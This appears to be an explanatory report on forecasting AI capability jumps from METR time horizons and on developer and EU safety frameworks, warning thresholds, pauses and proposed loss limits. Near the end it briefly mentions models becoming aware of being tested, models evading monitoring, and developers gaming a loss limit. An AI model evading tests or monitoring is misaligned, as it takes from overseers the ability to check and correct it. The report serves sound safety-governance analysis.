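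Mixing internal and public models on one chart can also distort the slope. Mowshowitz notes that including recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9. Internal models are evidence of faster progress, but the forecaster has to date every model in the same way. Suppose a chart shows older models at their release dates but shows the newest when staff began using it, two months before release. Twelve months of progress would then appear to have taken ten, and the recent slope would look 20% too steep.

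### Grading the clues

Developers rarely publish a model's size or training compute, so outsiders have to infer them. The grades in this table are judgements.

| Clue | What it helps to estimate | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside test of a finished model or late snapshot | Ability | High, but check who could edit the results |
| Developer's own figure, with a date and method | Ability, loss or compute | Fairly high, but check the wording |
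| Knowledge cutoff (where the model's training text ends) | Whether two models share a base model | Medium |
| Price per token | Size | Low to medium |
| Outsiders' estimate of compute | Training compute | Low to medium |
| Leak or rumour | Whether a model exists | Low |

Before GPT-5 came out, AI Futures Project used several of these clues to guess what it would be. Models with different knowledge cutoffs are unlikely to share a base model, and models with similar prices are probably similar in size. Price is only a rough guide to size, though. GPT-4.5's output cost about 15 times as much as GPT-4o's, but AI Futures Project guessed that GPT-4.5 was only about five times as big, because large models are harder to run and OpenAI may have added a larger markup.

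AI Futures Project concluded that GPT-5 would probably be GPT-4.5, or a new model of similar size, with reasoning training. It expected OpenAI to use about $10^{27}$ FLOP. Epoch AI's later estimate is about 15 times lower, though speculative. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller model. AI Futures Project had considered a smaller base model with much more post-training, but thought it slightly less likely. Its reasoning was sensible, but it could not tell from the clues how OpenAI would divide its compute.

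An official statement can be true and still mislead a forecaster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Someone who read only that statement might reasonably have guessed 1.5, but in a private version the company's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be above two, though it considered its estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

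Outside tests have limits too. METR found that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but it relied partly on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the text before METR approved it. A forecaster can learn the direction of the change from this finding, but not its size.

### Extending the trend at two speeds

Extending the trend in a general scale of ability usually gives better forecasts than extending the trend in a single benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues tested both approaches on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. They scored only predictions of the best models at each point.

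Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from release date or training compute. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, then converted it into a benchmark score with an S-curve. One measure was close to an average over other benchmarks, and the other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers.

| Route to the benchmark score | Typical error starting from compute, in points | Typical error starting from release date, in points |
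| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through scores on other benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best methods started from the release date, which stands in for everything that developers improve over time, including methods that compute figures leave out. The date works only for leading models. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all models, including weak ones, it did worse than compute, Elo or other benchmarks. The differences in the table are uncertain because there were few leading models to predict and some test periods lasted only two months.

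For the worked example, the general scale is the logarithm of METR's time horizon. If the horizon starts at $H_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

In six months, 27 hours becomes about 86 hours with the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported, or about 49 hours with the seven-month doubling time that METR found for 2019 to 2025.

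The faster rate deserves more weight because horizons have grown at about that pace since 2024. But in early 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and at a 3.6-month doubling time, that should have reached about 70 hours by November, rather than 27. Growth from 12 to 27 hours implies a doubling time of about eight months, which is a reason to take the slower rate seriously. The most likely explanation is that METR's newer tasks are harder, or that the uncertain 12-hour estimate was too high, but slower growth could also have contributed.

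If there is no jump, and the faster rate has a 70% chance and the slower one 30%, the weighted average is about 75 hours.

The forecaster should fit the trend to the best models at each date, not to one product line. In dprkay's version of METR's chart, Anthropic's smaller, non-Mythos models improve by about 34.8 AECI points a year, while its larger Mythos models improve by 27 to 29. If both trends continued, the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. dprkay suggests that the smaller models are catching up because Anthropic can now train them on the output of Mythos models, which can't keep them improving faster for long.

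### Scale-ups and new methods

The trend already includes growth in compute, so forecasters who add the full effect of a huge training run to it count some of that growth twice. Suppose a developer confirms that its next model used ten times as much compute as the one it released six months earlier. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, or twofold in six months, so the new model used about five times as much compute as the trend would predict.

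To turn this into hours, assume that the ordinary twofold growth produces half of the 1.67 doublings in the horizon expected over six months. Each doubling of compute is then worth 0.83 doublings of the horizon. The extra fivefold growth would multiply the forecast by

$$2^{0.83 \times \log_2 5} \approx 3.8$$

Counting the whole tenfold increase would multiply it by 6.8, because that would include the ordinary growth twice. Even 3.8 is probably too high, since each further increase in compute tends to bring a smaller gain.

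Forecasters should also avoid counting the effect of a training method twice. The faster trend already includes reasoning training, so its use in a future model is no reason to raise the forecast. A method that none of the earlier models used might justify a higher forecast. But if the forecaster raises the central estimate for that method, they should also lower the probability of a jump, because the jump scenario partly covers new methods.

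The adjustment in the worked example is zero because the question covers the best public model from any company, and the forecaster knows of no confirmed scale-up or new method that goes beyond the trend.

Zhang and colleagues fitted an upper limit that 98% of scores should fall below, which can be used to detect the arrival of a new method. If the method makes models better without more pretraining, more than 2% of new models will score above the limit. The probability that three or more of the next ten models would do so by chance is less than one in a thousand. That calculation assumes the models are independent, so three models from one company would be weaker evidence.

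### From hours to scores

A time horizon can be converted into a success rate using the logistic curve that METR fits. For a task that takes a person $t$ hours, a model with horizon $H$ succeeds with probability

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta \log_2 (H/t)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $\beta$ is 0.6, today's model, with a 27-hour time horizon, would complete about 42% of tasks that take a person 40 hours, roughly a working week. The slower trend would raise this to 54% by May 2027, and the faster one to 66%.

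Those percentages look much closer together than 49 and 86 hours, though both pairs come from the same two forecasts. The conversion also assumes that each doubling in length makes tasks harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian found that this assumption fails for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, and nobody has enough very long tasks to know whether it holds at 80 hours.

For other benchmarks, the forecaster can extend the ECI and use Epoch AI's formula. The formula requires each benchmark's difficulty and slope, which are poorly known for new tests.

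### How wide should the range be?

Pimpale and colleagues' own forecasts show how to use past errors. In February 2025 they predicted that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified by January 2026. They used the route from release date through Elo, which had a typical error of 9.5 points. If errors follow a normal distribution, an 80% interval extends 1.28 times as far on each side:

$$87 \pm 1.28 \times 9.5 \approx 75 \text{ to } 99$$

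The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, well inside that range but about six points below the forecast. The forecasters had warned that the forecast might be too low, because their method ignored the longer thinking of reasoning models.

An interval based on this error is still likely to be too narrow, because the forecast was for almost a year ahead, while the tests covered much shorter periods. Forecasts of dates were far less certain. The 95% interval for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified ran from October 2025 to September 2027. For matching human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, it ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Both intervals extended further towards late dates than early ones.

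Time horizon estimates and forecasts also have large errors. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% range of 170 to 729 minutes. By late November 2026, the actual horizon was about 1.7 times what Greenblatt's August 2025 forecast implied. Extending the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 at the faster rate gives about 2.6 times the actual horizon.

These errors support an assumed 80% range from half to twice each trend's value. The range covers measurement noise, errors in the slope and variation in release timing. For example, if horizons double every 3.6 months, a one-month release delay reduces the horizon at a fixed date by about 18%.

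The systematic error in human times that ErnestScribbler considered would change the 27-hour starting figure and the May result by the same proportion. It would therefore not affect a forecast of the number METR will publish, though it would affect how accurately "83 hours" reflects real work.

### The chance of a jump

A factor-of-two range around the trend doesn't give enough weight to a sudden, large gain. One way to estimate the chance of a jump is to count earlier ones. Since GPT-4's release in March 2023, there have been two plausible cases: the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. If jumps come at random at a constant rate of $\lambda$ a month, the chance of at least one in $t$ months is

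$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

Two jumps in 44 months imply a 24% chance of another in the next six months. If only one was a real jump, the chance is 13%. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, and the faster trend already includes the gains from both cases, so 15% is a reasonable assumption.

The size of a jump is even less certain. METR's longest horizon at 80% success roughly doubled when it added Mythos Preview. To allow for a larger jump, I assume the horizon would be triple the faster trend's forecast, or about 257 hours. That equals nearly six months of extra progress at the faster rate.

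The other 85% goes to the two trends in the 70:30 split, which gives these rounded weights:

| Scenario | Assumed weight | Central forecast | Assumed 80% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven-month doubling | 25% | 49 hours | 24 to 98 hours |
| 3.6-month doubling | 60% | 86 hours | 43 to 171 hours |
| Jump | 15% | 257 hours | 129 to 514 hours |

To combine them, the forecaster asks how likely the result is to fall below a given number of hours in each scenario, multiplies by the scenario's weight and adds up. On a logarithmic scale, each scenario is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.78 doublings, which is what a factor-of-two 80% range implies. The chance of a result below $h$ hours is

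$$F(h) = 0.25\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\log_2(h/49)}{0.78}\right) + 0.60\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\log_2(h/86)}{0.78}\right) + 0.15\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\log_2(h/257)}{0.78}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than $z$ standard deviations above its mean. Trying different values of $h$ gives the points where the total reaches 10%, 50% and 90%:

| Result below | Contribution from slower trend | Contribution from faster trend | Contribution from jump | Total |
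| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 hours | 7% | 3% | 0% | 10% |
| 83 hours | 21% | 29% | 0% | 50% |
| 240 hours | 25% | 58% | 7% | 90% |

The median is therefore about 83 hours, with an 80% interval from 35 to 240 hours. This corresponds to a success rate of about 65% on 40-hour tasks, with an interval from 47% to 83%. The forecast gives a 40% chance that the best public model will pass 100 hours and about a 19% chance that it will pass 167 hours, a working month.

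Without the jump scenario, the median would be 73 hours and the interval about 33 to 156. Including it therefore changes the median modestly but raises the top of the interval by more than half. The choice between the two trends also has little effect on the median, which would still be about 74 hours if they had equal weights.

### Updating on partial evidence

Suppose that in February 2027 OpenAI reports a pretraining loss of 0.70 for a new model. The forecaster should ask how likely that news would be in each scenario, then reweight them:

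$$\text{new weight} = \frac{\text{old weight} \times \text{chance of the news in that scenario}}{\text{sum of the same product over all scenarios}}$$

We assume the chance of such a low loss by February is 15% under the slower trend, 30% under the faster one and 60% if a jump is coming. The weight on the slower trend then falls from 25% to about 12%, the weight on the faster trend falls from 60% to about 59%, and the weight on a jump rises from 15% to about 29%. The median rises from 83 to about 104 hours, and the interval becomes 42 to 330 hours.

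OpenAI's loss began falling faster in early 2026 without a matching change in the ECI, so a low loss is weak evidence of a jump in ability. For this reason, the news is assumed to be only twice as likely with a jump as under the faster trend.

Testing an early checkpoint, a version saved before training has finished, gives much stronger evidence because it measures the ability itself. Suppose METR instead reports in February that a checkpoint due for release in April has a horizon of 150 hours. If the model comes out in time, it will probably score near 150, so much of the remaining uncertainty is about its release date. Suppose also that it has an 80% chance of release by 20 May, that the final horizon typically differs from the checkpoint's by half a doubling, and that the original forecast applies in the other 20% of cases. The median then rises to about 140 hours, with an interval from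 about 73 to 235. The lower end of the interval rises a lot, while the upper end hardly changes.

A single noisy measurement can also move a forecast too far. On 14 January 2026 Cotra predicted a best horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. In March, after METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. The change was reasonable, because Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and ten months of progress remained. But by late November the best public figure was 27 hours, so the January forecast would have scored better. METR's tasks had changed in the meantime, so this doesn't show that Cotra was wrong about the models.

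Forecasters can also update a complex model by keeping only the simulations that match new evidence. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model simulates many possible futures. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI had sped up progress to about 1.7 times its usual rate by November 2026. In those simulations, the median date for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, because the speed-up had then grown less steeply in the past than in most of the simulations they had first kept. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

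The February date warrants caution because fewer than 4% of the simulations had reached that speed-up. The filtered forecast therefore depends on unusual simulations from a model that had just failed a test. Lifland and colleagues recognised this and looked for errors in the model but reached no firm conclusions. METR's estimate is also uncertain, so a better filter would also keep simulations with somewhat smaller or larger speed-ups, but give them less weight.

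### Recording and scoring

The forecaster should save each version with its date, weights and reasons, and never overwrite an old one. For an 80% interval from $l$ to $u$, a common score adds the interval's width to a penalty for missing:

$$S = (u - l) + 10 \times (\text{distance from the interval to the result})$$

Lower scores are better, and there is no penalty if the result falls inside the interval. The factor of 10 suits an 80% interval because forecasters then score best on average by giving the interval they actually believe. Measuring everything in doublings is sensible because a miss of 20 hours matters much more at 30 hours than at 300.

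The interval from 35 to 240 hours is about 2.8 doublings wide. A more confident forecaster might give 60 to 120 hours, which is one doubling wide. If the result is 90 hours, the narrower forecast scores 1.0 and the wider one scores 2.8, where lower is better. If the result is 40 hours, the narrower forecast misses by 0.58 doublings and scores 6.8, while the wider one still scores 2.8.

Saving the reasons behind a forecast can help show what went wrong, though one result can't show whether someone's 80% intervals are well calibrated. A result of 250 hours would be a reason to rethink the assumptions about jumps if it followed a confirmed tenfold scale-up, but after steady monthly gains it would suggest that the assumed doubling times were too long.

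## How do developers and regulators allow for a jump nobody forecast?

Developers can't rule out a jump, so they try to catch one before it does harm. They test models during and after training, and act when a result reaches a warning level set below the level of real concern, which leaves a safety margin. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published fixed intervals for these tests, and all three later adopted looser rules.

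These rules appear in what the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls frontier AI safety frameworks. A developer's framework names the abilities that would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical backgrounds make biological or nuclear weapons. The developer doesn't have to predict exactly when such an ability will arrive, as long as it notices the ability in time.

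### How wide should the margin be?

Suppose a developer decides that any model with a time horizon of 167 hours, a working month, needs stronger safeguards. In the worst case, a model scores just below the warning level, so the developer carries on until the next test. It then needs time to study the result and put the safeguards in place. The warning level $W$ therefore has to be

$$W = \frac{L}{2^{(\tau + a)/d \,+\, e}}$$

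Here $L$ is the level of concern, $\tau$ is the number of months between tests, $a$ is the number of months the developer needs to act, and $d$ is the doubling time. The allowance $e$, measured in doublings, covers what better prompts, tools or post-training could add after the test. The table assumes $a = 1$.

| Doubling time | Months between tests | Warning level with no allowance | Warning level with half a doubling allowed |
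| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | 3 | 112 hours | 79 hours |
| 3.6 months | 1 | 114 hours | 80 hours |
| 3.6 months | 3 | 77 hours | 55 hours |
| 3.6 months | 6 | 43 hours | 31 hours |

A developer that tested every three months when horizons doubled every seven months can keep nearly the same warning level at today's pace by testing monthly. If it tests every six months instead, the warning level falls to 31 hours, barely above the 27 hours the best public models have already reached.

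This allows only for steady progress. To allow for a sudden tripling as well, the developer that tests every three months would have to lower its warning level from 55 hours to 18. Public models are already past 18 hours, but at the current rate they won't reach 167 hours for about another nine months. Developers can easily ignore a warning that comes so early, because acting on it is burdensome.

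Testing checkpoints during training is a less burdensome defence against a jump than lowering the warning level, because it shortens the interval between tests and leaves the warning level where it is. But a base model checkpoint can look much weaker than the finished product, so the developer has to do some quick post-training before testing it. An ability can also appear between two checkpoints, as one did in the small models that Baherwani and colleagues studied.

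The allowance for later improvements is harder to set. Pimpale and colleagues handled this with two forecasts for each benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified in January 2026, they predicted 54% for agents whose developers had put little effort into tools and prompts, and 87% for the best agents. A developer that tests with a basic set-up should add a similar gap to its result before comparing the total with the warning level.

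Some developers have set the interval between tests by compute instead of months. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. It also called for a sixfold safety margin between the warning level and the dangerous level. The effective compute of a model just below the warning level could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still need to grow another 1.5-fold to reach the dangerous level.

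A compute interval partly adjusts itself, because tests come sooner when training runs grow faster. But it can miss improvements that use little compute. Reasoning training added little compute to o1, for example, but Epoch AI estimated that the gain on one science benchmark was equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute. That gain was larger than the sixfold margin, but a developer that counted only compute would have had no reason to run a new test. Anthropic's first policy also called for tests every three months, partly to catch such improvements.

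### What the companies require

Anthropic has since changed its policy several times. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It kept the fourfold trigger but extended the time limit from three months to six. It also required staff to forecast informally whether more training or better prompting would raise the results before the next full round of tests.

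Anthropic (2026) rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, replacing the fixed compute trigger with risk reports due every three to six months. In April, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request outside reviews of the reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, is organised around the reports, a roadmap of safety work and recommendations for the whole industry.

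Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses unreleased models and describes a review done before staff start using a new model. Anthropic says one limitation of its analysis is that dangerous abilities or tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches one threshold in version 3.4 if it observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI also has to be a plausible cause. Including expected progress is sensible, because a company that waits for a clear measurement may be well past the threshold by the time it has one.

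It is hard to know whether progress has doubled. Anthropic's private estimate in August was just under two, as Brinsa describes, and METR's later assessment gave a range of about 1.3 to 3. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.5, a company that wants to act before the true figure reaches two should act when its estimate reaches about 1.3. In November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, thinks it had already done so. Anthropic then activated part of the policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

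In its first framework, a draft from December 2023, OpenAI promised new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* dropped that rule and required safeguards before release for a model that reached the "High" level in a category such as cybersecurity. A model that had reached the "Critical" level, or that OpenAI forecast would reach it, needed safeguards during development, even if the company never released it. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 OpenAI announced a newer framework covering the whole life of a model. OpenAI had begun that summer to assess the risks of internal training and use.

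Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, set a goal of testing models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In February 2025 the company replaced these numbers with a promise to test its most powerful models regularly. It still sets an alert threshold to flag models that could reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests, and it can test more often or move the threshold if progress speeds up. This follows the same reasoning as the formula above, but without the numbers. The September 2025 version called for a safety review before the release of a model that had reached a dangerous level. For models that can speed up AI research, it extended the review to large-scale internal use.

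Looser rules may not mean less testing. Effective compute is hard to measure, and a company that releases a model every month or two probably tests more often than its old rule required. But replacing the fourfold trigger with the word "regularly" removes a definite threshold that an auditor could check.

### What the EU asks for

The EU's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is unusual in asking developers for dated forecasts. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it.

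A company that signs the code has to define levels of severity for each major risk and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies. The company also has to explain its assumptions and how uncertain it is. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, which can depend on time, training compute or stage of development.

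The code also requires a developer's safety margin to allow for improvements after the test, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. A developer that has repeatedly underestimated progress therefore has a reason to widen its margin. The code sets no minimum size, though, so two developers with the same record could choose very different margins.

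The AI Act also requires developers to do a little forecasting. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass $10^{25}$ FLOP of training compute, even if training isn't finished. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about twice that much.

### Waiting before the next model

Testing helps less if a new model starts improving its successor before anyone has studied it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent this, along with risk assessments, audits and evaluators who work inside the companies. InfoQ reports that under his proposal, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and regulators could extend the wait.

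Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would limit a company to about 26 rounds of self-improvement a year, and a 90-day wait would limit it to four. Real training runs take months, so 14 days would rarely slow development today. Amodei argues that the wait still rules out the fastest loop, in which a model starts work on its successor as soon as its own training ends. But 14 days leaves little time for outside checks, since METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks.

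Anthropic has also postponed training its newest model by at least six weeks, according to InfoQ. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models. Pausing release does not reduce the risks from the company's own use of a model.

### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki's proposal of 22 November would not require developers to predict which abilities come next. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the key passage. Developers would agree on a first limit, based on loss "and other measurements", with others to follow. They would not cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's chain of thought.

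Loss suits this purpose because it is the one property of an untrained model that developers can forecast well. A company could use scaling laws to tell before a run started whether the model was likely to cross the limit. Pachocki warns that developers may not yet be testing for the abilities that will appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He also expects models at that level to be harder to audit and more aware of being tested, which would make the usual warning tests less reliable.

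Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee who, speaking personally, thinks loss is a much better basis for limits than compute alone, because better methods let companies do more with the same compute. Several OpenAI employees said the company wasn't making a specific proposal yet and that correcting for differences between tokenizers would be easy.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the idea on 4 December and agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he listed three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) summarises them.

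First, loss does not reflect whatever reinforcement learning adds. A loss limit of 0.88 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily game the measure by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. As a crude example, a developer could blend its model's predictions with random guessing, so that 5% of the probability was spread evenly over all tokens. The loss would rise by up to $-\ln 0.95 \approx 0.05$, about as much as OpenAI's published losses fell every four months in 2026. The model would still rank the possible next tokens in the same order, and a line of code could undo the blend. An inspector with access to the model would catch this, but might not catch a subtler change in training. Davidmanheim still thinks loss is harder to game than most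 of the alternatives.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to Lorica, Kaplan also replied that companies could use the wait to find better training methods. They might then advance very quickly when the limit was lifted, in which case the limit would have helped cause a jump.

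Kaplan suggests tracking three things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki had already asked for measurements other than loss, so the two disagree less than they seem to. The three additions would have flagged o3. But nobody can measure them before the model exists, whereas a developer can forecast loss. A sensible approach would use forecast loss to decide whether a training run may start, and the other three measures to decide whether staff may use the resulting model.

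Some critics would rather limit the inputs to AI development. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers caps on compute and objects that nobody knows how to show that crossing a limit has become safe. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which uses of compute such a cap should cover. They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than let companies relabel research to escape the cap. Such a cap would slow progress from both pretraining and reinforcement learning. It wouldn't prevent a jump from a new method that needs little compute, but it would leave companies less compute to build on that method.

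### What outsiders need to see

To check a developer's forecast, outsiders need the original version, with a date that nobody can change, and the results of the smaller runs behind it. They also need to know how much compute went into pretraining and reinforcement learning, when staff first used the model, and how many tokens and which tools it had in each test. Without these details, they would struggle to tell a good forecast from one that the developer adjusted afterwards.

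Current practice falls well short of this. The EU's code lets companies send full documents to regulators and publish only a summary. Anthropic's public risk report in August gave a more reassuring account of its research speed-up than the private version did. METR saw the private version and much more. It could publish its main conclusions and say which depended on evidence Anthropic had removed, so readers at least know what is missing. METR took no payment for the work, though Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic supplied free tokens.

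Anthropic gave confidentiality as its reason for the redactions, and the case for it is serious. If competitors saw how much a new method saves, they would learn that the saving is possible and perhaps where to look for it. If they caught up faster, everyone would have less time to prepare for the next model. Pachocki acknowledged a similar drawback when he published OpenAI's losses, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

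Developers have a stronger case for keeping their methods secret than their forecasts. A developer could give an evaluator a sealed forecast before training and publish it after the model is released, when it would be less useful to competitors. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-4's coding ability, registering its predictions before training finished and publishing some of them afterwards. The evaluator would have to hold every forecast the company made, because a company that chose which ones to publish could pick only those that came true.
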